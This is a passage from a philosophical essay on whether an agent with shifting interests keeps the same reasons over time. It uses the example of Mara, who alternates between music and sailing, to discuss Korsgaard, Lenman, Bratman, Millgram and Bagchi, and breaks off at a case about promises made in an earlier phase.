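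*Prudence and Perdurance* also defends a limited form of prudence, on which every agent-stage has some reason to promote the welfare of each later stage of the same person. The paper derives this reason from what the stage wants, or would want under better conditions of reflection. The difficult case is a boy of thirteen who doesn't care at all what happens to him at eighty-nine, and apparently wouldn't care even after reflection. If the argument works for him, it should also give Mara, on a music day, a lasting reason not to neglect her sailing phases entirely. That reason could be weak, and other reasons could outweigh it.

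### Korsgaard's reply

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard accepts for the sake of argument that a person is not, in any deep sense, identical to the one who will have her body's future experiences, but argues that a person still has practical reasons to regard herself as one agent over time.

She begins with what makes someone one person at a single moment. Surgeons have sometimes cut the nerves that connect the two halves of a patient's brain, and one such patient tried to hug his wife with one arm and push her off with the other. If the two halves try to move the body in contradictory ways, neither gets anything done. A person has to resolve her conflicts because she has only one body to act with. A person also has to think of herself as choosing between her desires, not just waiting to see which is strongest. This commits her to some principle or way of choosing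 that she regards as her own.

Korsgaard extends the argument over time by pointing out that most things people care about take time. A person who chooses a career or a friendship relies on her later self to carry it on. In Korsgaard's words, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She thinks we can't make sense of an agent who exists only in the present and has reasons independent of her future. She compares a person to a state, which citizens create by adopting a way of making decisions together, rather than a nation, which exists because of a shared history.

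Mara's music phases and sailing phases share a body and a bank account. She can't take both courses, and whichever she chooses, some lessons will probably fall in the wrong phase. So she needs a way of making decisions that holds across phases. But many rules would meet this need, such as finishing whatever she has started or giving each interest an equal share of her money. Korsgaard's argument therefore gives more support to the claim that Mara needs some constant principle than to the claim that her reason to take the piano course persists on a sailing day.

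Another part of Korsgaard's view seems to count against fixed reasons. She thinks the connections people make through their own agency matter more than those that just happen to hold. A belief someone has examined and accepted is more fully her own than one she absorbed in childhood. So a person can change drastically and remain the same person, as long as she brings about the change herself or is responsible for it. If wholly external forces change her, she loses this continuity.

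Mara's shifts fall between the two, since no surgeon causes them but she doesn't choose them either. If she only undergoes them, then by this standard each shift may damage her identity more than a greater change she had chosen. But Korsgaard allows that a person can make a desire more her own by endorsing it on reflection, even if it simply arose in her. If Mara endorses each interest when it arrives, or endorses living with both, she may restore some of the unity that the shifts disturb. Korsgaard later went further and questioned whether someone who only follows her impulses is acting at all.

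### Anomaly's objections to Korsgaard

Anomaly thinks that the argument from projects proves much less than Korsgaard needs. Projects and friendships take time, but they needn't take a whole life. A person can complete a worthwhile project in a few weeks, and a friendship can end after a few months. So the argument shows only that an agent must last as long as her projects do. Mara could learn a short piece within a single music phase without relying on any other. She needs the unity Korsgaard describes when she considers a course lasting several months, but this doesn't show that she has a reason to take on anything so long.

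He also discusses Korsgaard's suggestion that if a series of agents occupied the same body, they would need one another's cooperation. He objects that a present self who helps a future self can't expect a present benefit in return, because causes don't work backwards. This objection is weaker in Mara's case than in most, because her interests return. On a music day, she wants to be able to play in later music phases too. If she keeps her sailing gear, she may be more likely to keep her scores when she next cares only about sailing, since she will remember how she treated the gear. So she may have a reason to cooperate with her sailing phases even if she doesn't care about them for their own sake. She would lose that reason if she learned that her interest in music would never come back.

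Anomaly's other main objection is to Korsgaard's claim that we can legitimately view ourselves from either a theoretical standpoint, as objects of scientific study, or a practical one, as agents deciding what to do. He argues that this leads to contradiction, because Picasso at seventy-five is the same person as Picasso at twenty-five from the practical standpoint but may not be from the theoretical one. We could avoid the contradiction by saying that what is true depends on the standpoint, but then we could never describe people as they really are.

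A belief might sometimes be useful even when the evidence is against it. In an example from Robert Nozick, a mother may do better not to believe that her son is guilty of a terrible crime, despite strong evidence in court. But this wouldn't show that her son is innocent, and Anomaly thinks that an equally useful belief in one's own unity wouldn't show that Parfit is wrong. He adds that practical decisions usually depend on theoretical beliefs. For example, someone deciding which train to take to Brooklyn needs to know where the trains go.

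Korsgaard can accept the point about trains, since she allows that beliefs about metaphysics may guide a person's choices, but she claims that they don't by themselves settle which future desires a person should treat as her own. Anomaly replies that Parfit starts from a normative claim, that people have reason to promote their own good, and uses facts about identity only to work out how far it extends. This defends Parfit against the charge of deriving values from facts. But it also means his argument can't persuade a simple desire theorist, who doesn't accept that Mara has reason to promote her own good regardless of what she wants.

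### How people judge someone who has changed

If theory doesn't settle how much weight to give desires, we might look at how people judge identity in practice. In five experiments, Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The Essential Moral Self*, found that people consider moral traits the part of the mind most essential to who someone is. Memory was also fairly important, particularly emotional and autobiographical memory, while perception and other basic mental abilities mattered least. As Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2015) describe the method, adults imagined that someone else's traits had changed and reported how much this would change the person. They thought that a change in moral traits, such as criminality or empathy, would change a person most.

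Mara's interests aren't moral traits. According to Heiphetz (2018), the 2014 experiments also showed that adults consider morally relevant characteristics more central to identity than preferences, memories or personality traits. So most people would probably say that a woman who switches from music to sailing is much the same person. They might judge the Russian nobleman differently, because his socialist ideals are moral. If we used these judgements to set the weights in the worked example, an interest in music would probably count for little. At a weight of 10 per cent, the connectedness between a music phase and a sailing phase is 0.93, and there is hardly any skip.

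Later work supports the main finding. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of replications. Its entry for the study, *The essential moral self*, lists one replication, by Feldman and Wong in 2025, and records it as successful. Feldman and Wong also compared morality with political ideology and religion. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of a research project, reports that moral change disrupts perceived identity more than memory loss does, whether the change is for better or worse. It also reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy give moral traits less priority over other mental traits, or none at all.

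In most of these experiments people judged someone else, but Mara has to decide how much to care about her own future. In a 2011 experiment on this question, Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky had students who were about to graduate read that graduation would change their identity either a great deal or very little. Those who read that it would change a great deal were less willing to wait for a larger reward. This suggests that people do discount their futures in something like the way Parfit describes. Parfit reported that he, too, became less concerned about his own future after he came to accept reductionism.

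This finding would be hard to apply directly to Mara. If she prefers a small reward now to a larger one in her next sailing phase, she may feel less connected to that phase, or she may doubt that she will enjoy the reward. An experimenter could try to separate these explanations by offering something she will want in every phase, such as relief from pain. If she still gave less weight to her sailing phases, reduced connectedness would be the better explanation.

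People's judgements about identity are also ambiguous. Strohminger and Nichols note that earlier studies found people think a partly changed self can partly survive. Someone who says that a man is "not the same person" after losing his conscience may mean only that he has changed a great deal. She might still expect him to repay his debts and think he should worry about his pension.

Even a clear result would leave the normative question open. Parfit distinguishes whether people who accept reductionism *would* care less about their futures from whether they would be justified in doing so. He thinks that evolution explains people's special concern for their own futures, and that they would have it even if nothing justified it. Similarly, students who care less about a future in which they expect to be different may be responding correctly to a weaker reason or making a common mistake.

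## Stability as a condition of having reasons

Most of the theories discussed so far agree that Mara has reasons in every phase but disagree about whether those reasons stay the same. A third possibility is that an agent whose interests changed often enough would have no reasons at all.

### Willing case by case

Korsgaard (1989) replied to Parfit that a person has practical grounds to regard herself as one agent over time. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she goes further and argues that a creature that decided each case in complete isolation from the others would not be an agent. She had made much the same argument in a 1999 article, which appeared in Spanish as *Autoconstitución en la ética de Platón y Kant* (2022).

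She begins with the difference between an action and something that happens in a person, such as a blush. Like Plato in the *Republic*, she compares a person to a city. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has gone to war only if the attacker is a soldier following the rulers' orders. A city acts only through its constitution, which fixes who may make proposals, who decides on them and who carries them out. A person's desire is like a citizen's proposal, and the person acts only if she decides to accept it. If the desire moves her body without that decision, the movement is just something that happens in her.

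The argument then runs as follows:

1. To act, a person must regard herself as the cause of what she does, and not some force within her.
2. To regard herself in this way, she must identify with the principle on which she chooses between her desires.
3. Someone who wills case by case identifies completely with whatever desire she is acting on at the moment.
4. So nothing distinguishes her from her desires, and she is only "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".
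5. So she is not an agent.

To conclude that she has no reasons, we have to add that only agents have them.

To support premise 2, Korsgaard describes someone who wants to do two incompatible things and has a principle that favours the first. If she saw the principle as just another force that happened to tip the balance, she would be a spectator of her own conflict. In an earlier version of the argument, from *The Sources of Normativity* and quoted in *Agency and Responsibility*, Korsgaard claims that if all of a person's decisions were particular, nobody could distinguish her acting from impulses taking effect in her body.

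A person who wills case by case treats her decision as having no implications for any other occasion. She can discard it afterwards and doesn't need a reason for changing her mind. This is unusual. Making a fresh decision on each occasion doesn't count as willing case by case, because occasions differ and a principle can take account of very specific circumstances. Allowing for exceptions doesn't count either. We expect a struck match to light, other things being equal, and if it doesn't, we look for an explanation, such as a gust of wind. Korsgaard thinks people should treat their principles similarly. Someone who decides to become a doctor because she wants to should revise her principle if she learns that society needs no more doctors.

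Whether someone wills case by case depends on how she makes her decisions, not on how long her desires last. A pianist who never lost interest in music could still treat each decision to practise as valid only once. Mara, who wants to play the piano on Friday and drops it on Saturday for no reason, may seem to will case by case, but she can follow the constant principle of serving her present interests. Korsgaard says that someone whose rule is to do whatever she is inclined to do has a universal principle. An agent whose interests changed every minute could have the same rule, so the argument doesn't show that changing interests destroy agency.

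An abrupt loss of interest can cast some doubt on an agent's account of her reasons. Suppose Mara decides on Friday to practise a sonata because it is beautiful, and the principle she acts on doesn't mention her interest in music. By Saturday she has lost that interest, but the sonata is just as beautiful. She must then either admit that her principle should have included her interest, or accept that she still has a reason to practise and is failing to respond to it. A desire theorist would take the first option, and someone who thinks reasons come from what is worth doing would take the second.

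### The democratic man and Jeremy

Plato's democratic man lives by the rule of following every inclination. He treats all his pleasures as equals and lets each take control in turn, as if by lot. Plato compared kinds of soul with the constitutions of cities, and he ranked this one fourth of five. In the best, reason rules for the good of the whole. Honour rules the second, money the third, and a single obsession the last. Korsgaard thinks the democratic man does act, but badly. She compares a bad action to a badly built house, which is still a house but does poorly what houses are for.

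Her modern example is a student called Jeremy, who sits down one evening to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk. On his walk, he goes into a bookshop to look at a book, but before he finds it he meets his friend Neil, who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home before his beer arrives, and his head hurts too much for him to study. By the end of the evening he has barely walked, and he has not found the book, drunk the beer or prepared for the exam.

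Korsgaard admits that Jeremy was unlucky that each of his desires undermined the one before. But she objects that it would also have been luck if they had fitted together, since he does nothing to shape them.

Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, asks in what sense Jeremy lacks unity. Jeremy follows his rule faithfully, since at every point he does what he most wants. He lacks commitment to any particular end, such as passing the exam. But a man with a single obsession has that commitment and is supposed to be even less unified than Jeremy. A wise person could also have the same evening. Suppose Jeremy is in love with Neil, and the book is a rare edition he has long wanted to give his father. He could then have good grounds for each change of plan and still come home with a headache and nothing done.

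The example shows that someone who follows his latest desire is likely to get little done, but not that he has no reasons. We understand Jeremy's evening only because he seems to have had a reason for each step. He went out because he was restless and left the bar because of the noise.

Garnett also doubts premise 2. In an example from Harry Frankfurt, a mother concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption, but then finds she can't sign the papers. She hasn't changed her mind about the reasons. She wants to keep this child, and she wants to act on that desire. She needn't think that other mothers should do the same, or that she should with another child. It is hard to deny that she acts, and she identifies with a desire about her own desires, not with a principle.

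Korsgaard could answer that the mother might step back from this desire too and see it as one more force within her. But people can step back from their principles in the same way. Garnett considers her suggestion that the regress stops at principles that make rational activity possible. He replies that the argument was supposed to show that such principles exist, so it can't assume them.

According to Pendlebury (2025), other critics of the image of stepping back object that it makes a person's desires look like alien impulses unconnected with her reason, though many of them doubt that Korsgaard intends this. On a music day, Mara feels more than a push towards the piano, because she is drawn to something in the music and could say what it is.

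### Creatures that live for the moment

Another argument for stability starts from what people care about. In *The Politics of the Self*, Lenman (2009) takes it from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, who defined consistency as sticking to what one has accepted, or as not accepting now what one will later be unwilling to stand by. Lewis thought that consistency of any kind would be pointless if people could never come to regret what they now value and do.

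Lenman imagines a planet whose few inhabitants, the Anchorites, live far apart and take no interest in one another. They need no shared rules because they never interact. He then imagines Super-Anchorites, who are just as indifferent to their own past and future. At each brief moment, a Super-Anchorite cares only about what it does and what happens to it then, so it doesn't mind dying in two hours or having wasted its youth. A human being could hardly live like this, because people depend on what their earlier selves did for them. A Super-Anchorite can because it wants only to eat plankton, and there is always plenty nearby.

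Stability has no value for these creatures, but people care today about what they did yesterday and will do tomorrow, and about careers and friendships that last for years. Concerns that extend over time can conflict. Lenman quotes G. K. Chesterton's example of a man who wants a blue world. The man makes slow progress if he paints one blade of grass blue every day, but none if his favourite colour changes daily. Lenman considers such a man "bad at living", even if his logic is sound.

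Super-Anchorites are indifferent to other times, but their tastes need not change. One of them might want plankton at every moment of its life. Chesterton's man has changing tastes, but he may care a great deal about the future, which is why the changes frustrate him. The Super-Anchorites therefore suggest that even a creature with no concern for other times can have a reason to eat what is in front of it, and can do so successfully. They don't show that a creature with unstable interests has no reasons.

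Mara falls between them. On a sailing day, she is indifferent to the piano but still cares whether she can pay next month's rent.

### "I wanted to"

Lenman comes closest to the third answer when he explains how stable attitudes make it possible to give reasons. Suppose someone reliably likes blue things and chooses a blue mug. If he asks himself why, he can answer that it is blue, which is a feature of the mug and not just a fact about himself. If his likes and dislikes fluctuated chaotically, he could explain this or any other choice only by saying "I wanted to". He could not say what was good about the thing he chose.

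It isn't clear that a liking has to last to give someone a reason. Suppose someone likes blue for only a minute. During that minute, she would take a blue mug over a red one and a blue scarf over a green one, and she would put the mug back if she found that it only looked blue under the shop's lights. "Because it's blue" seems to explain her choice well, even if she no longer likes the colour a minute later. Now suppose someone else takes a blue mug but refuses a blue plate and a blue jug at the same time, although he sees no relevant difference between them. He can't explain his choice of mug just by its colour. The explanation depends on a pattern in what a person would choose, and that pattern can hold at one time without lasting.

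Lenman could reply that people usually explain their choices afterwards, when the minute is over and the colour no longer appeals. But an adult can say that as a child she collected stickers because they were shiny, though she no longer cares for shiny things. He could also point out that such a brief liking leaves almost no time for a pattern to show. This makes it harder for others, and perhaps for the agent herself, to know what her reason was, but it doesn't follow that she had none.

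An agent can also have a reason without being able to cite it. On Hubin's view, a man with a sudden urge to splash through puddles has a reason to splash, even if all he can say is that he felt like it. On Parfit's view, the fact that a burn will hurt gives someone a reason to avoid it, however her likes and dislikes change. Lenman's argument shows how stable attitudes help people to see their reasons as coming from the things they choose. It would show that an unstable agent has no reasons only if a reason had to be something the agent could describe in that way.

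### Purposes without the categorical imperative

Korsgaard and Lenman both think that agents need some kind of unity, but they disagree about where it comes from. In lectures in 2002, Korsgaard argued that the only law of practical reason is Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that they could will as universal laws. Lenman replies to one of her arguments for this.

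In her example, Arthur travels from Vermont to New York to buy paper clips. The trip gets him the paper clips but makes no sense. A rule about taking the means to one's ends can't explain what is wrong with it, since going to New York is a way of getting paper clips. She argues that something else must determine whether the whole action, making the journey for the sake of the paper clips, is worth doing. She thinks only a categorical imperative could do this.

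Lenman answers that we only need to know more about Arthur's purposes. Arthur doesn't want to spend the time and money, he is in no hurry for paper clips, and he is happy with the ones in local shops. Lenman's fuller example is Ernest, who is having lunch at a restaurant in Sheffield. Ernest is eating at noon because he teaches at eleven and at one. He chose the restaurant for its good vegetarian food, because he is meeting Jane, a vegetarian he would like to know better. He ordered a salad for his health, though he would enjoy a steak more. Once we know all this, there seems to be nothing left for the categorical imperative to explain. Ernest's purposes are stable, they fit together, and he would endorse most of them on reflection. Lenman thinks that, from Ernest's own point of view, such a set of purposes simply is a set of reasons.

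A Kantian can reply that a list of purposes doesn't settle what to do. Ernest wants both the steak and the health benefits of the salad, and something has to determine which he acts on. In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard raises a similar problem for a different view, on which reasons are separate from one another, by asking why anyone should expect such reasons to favour one course of action. The Kantian can add that we understand Ernest's lunch only because we assume that he gives the same considerations the same weight in relevantly similar cases. Garnett explains that the categorical imperative in *Self-Constitution* requires little more than this. It requires people to act on what they take to be reasons, and Korsgaard needs further arguments to get from there to morality. If so, Lenman's description of Ernest already assumes what Lenman says we can do without.

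Lenman doesn't think that a heap of purposes is enough, so this reply, though good against anyone who does, doesn't apply to him. He holds that people reflect because their desires conflict, and that reflection can give them policies and ideals that are more coherent than their desires. He would say that Ernest brings his purposes into order because he cares about living without constant conflict. Someone who didn't care about this would be very odd, but not necessarily irrational. Korsgaard thinks that a person must have this kind of order to be an agent at all. Neither view implies that Mara's love of music gives her a reason to practise on a sailing day, and both allow her to give the same weight to whatever interest she has at the time.

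Ernest's case also suggests why sudden changes are disturbing. Lenman imagines finding him that evening in New York, eating a steak with Samantha, whose company he doesn't much enjoy. If he saw nothing strange in this, we would begin to lose our sense of who he was, especially if he made a habit of it. Mara is easier to understand. Her friends can't predict her shifts, but once they know she is in a sailing phase, they know roughly what she will want until it ends.

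### How much stability, and for what

The claim that agents need stability may mean that they need it to have reasons, to act effectively, or to live a life they can endorse. The examples of Jeremy and Chesterton's man support the second reading, because both men have reasons for what they do but their actions achieve nothing.

How much stability an agent needs to act effectively depends on how long the task takes. Suppose Mara has a one in ten chance of shifting each day, so that her phases last about ten days on average. Her chance of going *n* days without a shift is 0.9 to the power of *n*. If she needs five days to learn a short piece, she has a 59 per cent chance of learning it without a shift. If the piano course lasts ninety days, her chance of finishing it without a shift is about 1 in 13,000.

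Mara can make progress in music even if her interests shift along the way. If she spends half of a ninety-day period in music phases, she can practise on about forty-five days, and she will mostly still have what she learned when her interest returns. Chesterton's man is worse off because he paints over his earlier work each time his favourite colour changes. Mara would be more like him if she sold her gear at every shift. So it matters how often interests change, and also whether each phase destroys what the previous one achieved.

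For the third claim, Lenman describes an ideal he calls normative unification. A person meets it fully if she always directs her life in ways she finds acceptable both then and at every other time. He takes from Hume the idea that a good life should be able to bear one's own survey. Other values can outweigh this ideal. A man who held neo-Nazi views as a teenager and now sees that they are hateful would be foolish to keep them for the sake of consistency. He can also discount his younger self's contempt for the decent life he goes on to lead, because that contempt is unreasonable.

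Valerie Tiberius argues that without stable commitments we have no standard by which to survey our lives. Lenman mostly agrees, but points out that we can still judge someone who wakes up every morning with entirely new plans and ideals, because his life fails by every standard he holds.

Conversely, a life can succeed by two conflicting standards. Lenman compares Fred, a conservative Christian, with Frank, a secular liberal. Frank would be proud to have lived the life of a pioneering trade unionist, and Fred would not. But both might admire a dedicated doctor. So someone who thought like Fred until middle age and like Frank afterwards could endorse his life from both points of view if he had been a dedicated doctor throughout. Lenman suggests that the Russian nobleman might look for a life of this kind, though there may not be one.

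These cases count against the claim that a person needs stable values to endorse her life. Mara's prospects are better than the nobleman's, because neither of her interests involves contempt for the other. A life with some music, some sailing and good friends might satisfy her in every phase. She might also come to endorse having both interests. Lenman cites Tiberius's point that what people endorse on reflection can be more stable than their ordinary desires, which vary with frustration and low mood.

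Now suppose an agent's interests change every minute. If this affects only his enthusiasms, and his memory, beliefs, policies and dislike of pain stay the same, he is like Mara, except that his interests change faster. He couldn't stay absorbed in a novel, but he could go to the dentist, and he could attend a course if he had a policy of turning up to lessons he had paid for.

If his policies and principles changed every minute too, he could finish only what takes less than a minute, and he would endorse his life as a whole only by accident. But he might still have reasons. If he touched a hot stove and minded the pain, almost any desire theory would give him a reason to pull his hand away, and Parfit's theory would give him one even if he didn't mind. He could even meet Korsgaard's requirement, because a principle is universal if it covers every relevantly similar case, however briefly someone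 holds it.

Mara's shortest phases last for days, and the third answer would be plausible only if the changes were much faster. Deliberating and moving take time, so if an agent's desires and principles changed every tenth of a second, none would last long enough to guide what he did. His movements would then be like the shifting of a heap, as Korsgaard describes, and there would be little point in saying that he had reasons for them.

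## Agents whose lives fall into segments

Mara's phases last long enough for her to deliberate and act well within each one. It is less clear whether she is fully rational if nothing connects what she decides in one phase with what she does in the next. The philosopher Michael Bratman describes in detail what such a connection involves. Elijah Millgram argues that people often do well without it.

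### Plans and policies

In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman observes that adults reflect on their motives, make plans and policies, and see themselves as agents who persist over time. Someone who has a plan, unlike someone who only has a desire, has settled what to do and needs a special reason to reopen the question. Millgram, in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's book of that name, gives the example of Timna, who plans to study for the next two hours and so doesn't need to consider going to the gym. Plans usually start out sketchy, and people fill in the details later. A person's plans must also fit her beliefs and one another, so she can't sensibly plan to be at two concerts on the same evening, even if she wants to be at both.

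A policy is an open-ended plan for a certain kind of situation. Some policies concern which of a person's desires she will count as reasons and how much weight she will give them. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, compares these to a hiring committee's decision to give great weight to a candidate's field and none to rank. A pianist might decide to give great weight to her wish to play well and none to her wish to impress her teacher. On Bratman's account, she values playing well if she wants to play well and has a policy of treating that desire as a reason. The policy must not conflict with her other policies of this kind, and she must not have it merely because having it is useful, for example because someone is paying her to have it.

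Such policies connect different parts of a life. The pianist practises on Thursday because of a plan she made on Monday, and she made the plan because of a policy she has had for years. Bratman thinks that psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time, and that lasting policies are an important part of that continuity. He concludes that these policies determine where she stands, so a desire is fully her own when one of them endorses it.

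Millgram objects that what holds a thing together need not represent it. A book's covers hold it together, but they may represent its contents poorly. He imagines someone who spends many summers planning how he would give away a fortune he will never have. His policies last for years and conflict with nothing else in his life, but they are only a daydream. So even if one of Mara's policies survived every shift, that alone wouldn't show that it expresses what she values.

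### What a shift does to a plan

Mara may still plan to take the piano course after she loses interest in music, since people often carry out plans they have lost all enthusiasm for. But the shift removes the desire the plan was meant to serve. Her policy of giving weight to that desire, even if she keeps it, now has nothing to apply to.

Bratman's early work suggests one reason for Mara to keep to the plan. People have limited time and attention, and would get little done if they kept reconsidering their decisions. But she has good reason to reconsider the piano course when she has completely lost interest in music. If she can see that another choice would now be better, the general benefits of not reconsidering don't give her much reason to stick with the course. Millgram compares someone who stuck with a plan for those benefits to a person who refuses to tell a lie that she knows will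 do good, when her only objection to lying is that it usually does harm.

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, distinguishes governing oneself at a particular time from governing oneself over time. In an example from Sartre, a young man must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French, and he can't compare the values involved. Suppose he decides to stay and later decides to fight. Each decision fits something he values, so he governs himself at both times. But Bratman thinks switching from one plan to the other makes him less self-governing over time.

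Bratman compares self-governance over time to several people acting together. Someone who decides in the morning how she will answer questions at an evening interview expects to act on that intention later and to fill in details that fit what she has already worked out. In the evening, she sees herself as carrying out the morning's plan. The comparison isn't perfect, since her evening self can't influence her morning self. But later generations of cathedral builders can't influence earlier ones either, and they still act together.

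So Mara can be rational on Friday and on Saturday without being self-governing across the two days. For Bratman, this gives her a reason to keep Friday's plan only if she cares about governing her life over time. He describes someone who resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party. At the party, more drinks seem like a good idea, though she knows she would regret them later. If she cares enough about governing her life, that concern can be enough for her to keep her resolution, and keeping it then fits what she cares about at the party too. If other concerns outweigh it, the resolution lapses.

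Bratman adds a condition about regret to deal with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone receives a large reward for intending to drink a toxin that will make him ill, and he gets the money before he is due to drink it. A concern for carrying out his plans might seem to favour drinking it. Bratman replies that the drinker would regret it afterwards, whereas the person at the party would be glad to have kept her resolution. Self-governance over time depends partly on how the agent will look back on her action once the plan is complete.

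This condition doesn't help Mara. If she is in a music phase when the piano course ends, she will probably be glad she took it. If she is in a sailing phase, she may regret not having spent the money on sailing. She can't predict which phase she will be in, so on Saturday she can't tell whether her case is more like the party or the toxin.

Mara would do better with a more general plan. Bratman notes that a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law still has the overall plan of earning a law degree. If Mara planned to spend equal amounts on music and sailing over the year, she could give up a particular piano course and still carry out her overall plan. Bratman thinks dropping the more specific plan would make her less self-governing only if she could have kept it while still acting on what she cared about at the time.

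On this account, a policy Mara adopts in one phase gives her a reason to follow it in the next only if doing so serves something she cares about then. Her concern for governing her own life could survive a shift between music and sailing. If she lost that concern too, her earlier decision would give her no reason of this kind on Saturday.

Millgram doubts that people care much about self-governance, because they enjoy romances and thrillers about being swept away, have children, and use their phones to rearrange their plans from one minute to the next. These examples show that people often give up some control in exchange for something else, but they may still care about it to some extent. His stronger objection is that an officer who lets his superiors run his life is still irrational if he refuses to take the necessary means to his ends. The same seems true of anyone else, so it is doubtful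 that a concern for self-governance explains what is wrong in either case.

### Millgram's case for segments

Millgram thinks Bratman's theory describes parts of a human life well but not the whole. Other animals adapt to their surroundings over evolutionary time, as giraffes did by growing long necks, while people adapt by learning and can do so more than once. In what he calls serial hyperspecialization, a person masters one niche, often a social role, and later moves to another. Someone might be a philosopher, then a party journalist, then a media consultant. Each role has its own standards and vocabulary, which outsiders may not understand. Policies work well within a role because its main features are stable, but they may be no help when it is time to leave.

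His main example is a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. The professor's policies are to follow the advice of his old doctoral supervisor, to ignore wild rumours when making important decisions, and to keep politics out of his career. Then he loses his post and has to wear a star. He hears terrible rumours about what is happening to people who have been arrested, but his supervisor tells him not to take things so seriously. The professor should abandon his policies and leave the country, but none of his policies requires him to.

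We can reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. A policy can guide someone intelligently only in situations for which she has in some way prepared.
2. People sometimes face situations they could not have prepared for, in which their policies are wrong even about what would be a good reason to change their minds.
3. If a choice is fully someone's own only when her policies govern it, then abandoning her policies in such a situation can't be fully her own choice.
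4. But it can be. If the professor leaves the country, he is thinking for himself.
5. So some choices are fully a person's own although her policies don't govern them.

An obvious reply is that a person can revise each of her policies by relying on the others, or have a general policy for emergencies. Millgram answers that even if every situation has a suitable policy, it doesn't follow that one policy suits them all. "Stop, look and listen" is good advice in some emergencies and bad advice in others. He adds that the rule-based artificial intelligence of the 1980s was in effect a failed attempt to find a policy that worked everywhere.

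Bratman could accept the conclusion, since he presents his theory as just one way for an agent to govern herself. Millgram grants this, but thinks the theory then leaves out the decisions that matter most. He makes a similar complaint about philosophers of science who can explain routine research but treat scientific revolutions as irrational.

The professor, however, presumably wanted to live all along, and the rumours he dismissed were about whether he would, so he may have been wrong only about which evidence to take seriously. Millgram's remarks on political ideals suggest a better example. A committed communist may have a ready answer to every objection and may have built her idea of a good life around communism. If she gives up the cause, she may have to change her mind about both the evidence and what is worth doing.

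Someone can be wrong about her reasons only if they don't depend entirely on her current policies. If the professor's policies determined his reasons, he had no reason to leave until he changed his policies, and so made no mistake by staying. Much more plausibly, he had a reason to leave as soon as he was in danger. Millgram's argument therefore supports the view that some reasons persist through a change of policy, though it doesn't show that they are timeless. Millgram says he is not defending moral realism, and a desire theorist could explain the professor's reason to leave by his lasting wish to live.

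Millgram thinks people are guided from one segment to the next by signals such as boredom, frustration and disappointment, rather than by policies. People can learn from these signals that what they are doing no longer suits them. Someone may act on such a signal without being able to explain why, and may even feel that it just happened, but Millgram thinks this can still be rational. He also thinks people need to be able to disown old habits during a change, by telling themselves that a policy is no longer theirs even though they keep acting on it.

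Millgram also concludes that personal identity does not depend on psychological continuity. A butterfly has little in common psychologically with the caterpillar it was, but it is the same animal, because changing in this way is part of how butterflies live. Millgram thinks the same is true of people who change roles. They may rightly discard their goals and policies, and even most of their memories, because this frees them to master something new. The earlier self still has a stake in how the later one fares, provided the person managed the change rationally. He suggests that a person is what underlies a series of agents, and should not identify herself with any one of them.

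### Are Mara's phases segments?

Mara's phases resemble Millgram's segments because each has its own aims and standards. They differ in other ways:

| | Millgram's segments | Mara's phases |
|---|---|---|
| Length | rarely less than several years | days or weeks |
| What ends them | changed circumstances, or signals such as boredom | nothing she can identify |
| What comes next | often something unforeseen | the other of two familiar interests |
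| What carries over | sometimes very little | memory, beliefs and abilities |

The second difference matters most. Boredom is useful if it tends to occur when a person has outgrown what she is doing. Because Mara's shifts are erratic, her loss of interest isn't evidence about music or how well it suits her. So Millgram's defence of responding to boredom doesn't show that her shifts are rational. His defence might apply if she kept a diary and found that the shifts usually came after weeks of poor progress, but then they wouldn't be erratic.

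His argument that no policy could connect the segments doesn't apply to her either. He makes an exception for people who regularly move between familiar roles, such as an employee who is professional at work and relaxed at home. Mara can't predict when her interests will switch, but she knows what both of them are and can tell which one she currently has. So she can follow a policy of practising in music phases, sailing in sailing phases, and never selling the equipment for either. In this respect she could be more unified than the professor. An agent who cared about chess, then bees, then Sanskrit, and never returned to an old interest couldn't have such a specific policy, but he could still make it a rule to keep some money aside for whatever came next.

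Mara's shifts also fail Millgram's condition that a person must manage the change rationally. She could still have a stake in her sailing phases on a music day, because Millgram doesn't claim that meeting this condition is the only way to have one. Psychological connectedness gives her a more obvious stake, since her memory and beliefs survive the shifts. A philosopher who becomes a journalist and forgets her philosophy has little connectedness with her later self, but she may meet Millgram's condition.

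The idea that a person is more than her current policies does apply to Mara. When she stops caring about music, she can still decide sensibly what to do next. Lacking a single set of policies for every phase doesn't by itself make her irrational.

### Whether changeability is a defect

The legal scholar Aditi Bagchi thinks changing one's mind can be a virtue. Most theories of promising hold that the power to bind ourselves makes us more autonomous. Bagchi replies in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People* that this power has a drawback, because it lets our old values govern us after we have acquired new ones.

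Bagchi argues that people's values at any given time are probably mistaken in some way, because people reason imperfectly and have incomplete information. An agent who recognises this should keep revising her values. If she merely inherited them from her former self, she would still have values but would no longer be exercising her capacity to form them. Bagchi compares a person to a democracy, which needs a stable constitution but also has to respond to what its citizens now believe.

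Bagchi accepts that a perfect reasoner with complete information would not need to revise her values. This limits how far the argument supports Mara, whose shifts come from neither new information nor reflection and so don't correct anything. Bagchi points out that a considered change can look sudden to people who can't see the reasons building up. Mara's friends might mistake her shifts for changes of this kind.

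Still, Mara would not necessarily be more rational if her interests never changed. Suppose another pianist's love of music is so fixed that she keeps practising even though it is ruining her hands. Her interests are stable, but she responds to reasons less well than Mara, who would stop. Bagchi also thinks people can reasonably disagree about how much stability to want. Mara's shifts may cost her money and leave her with unfinished courses without being a failure of reason, and they also give her two absorbing pursuits.

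### Promises made in an earlier phase

On a music day in March, Mara promises her neighbour that she will play the piano at his daughter's wedding in June. By June she is in a sailing phase and would rather go sailing.

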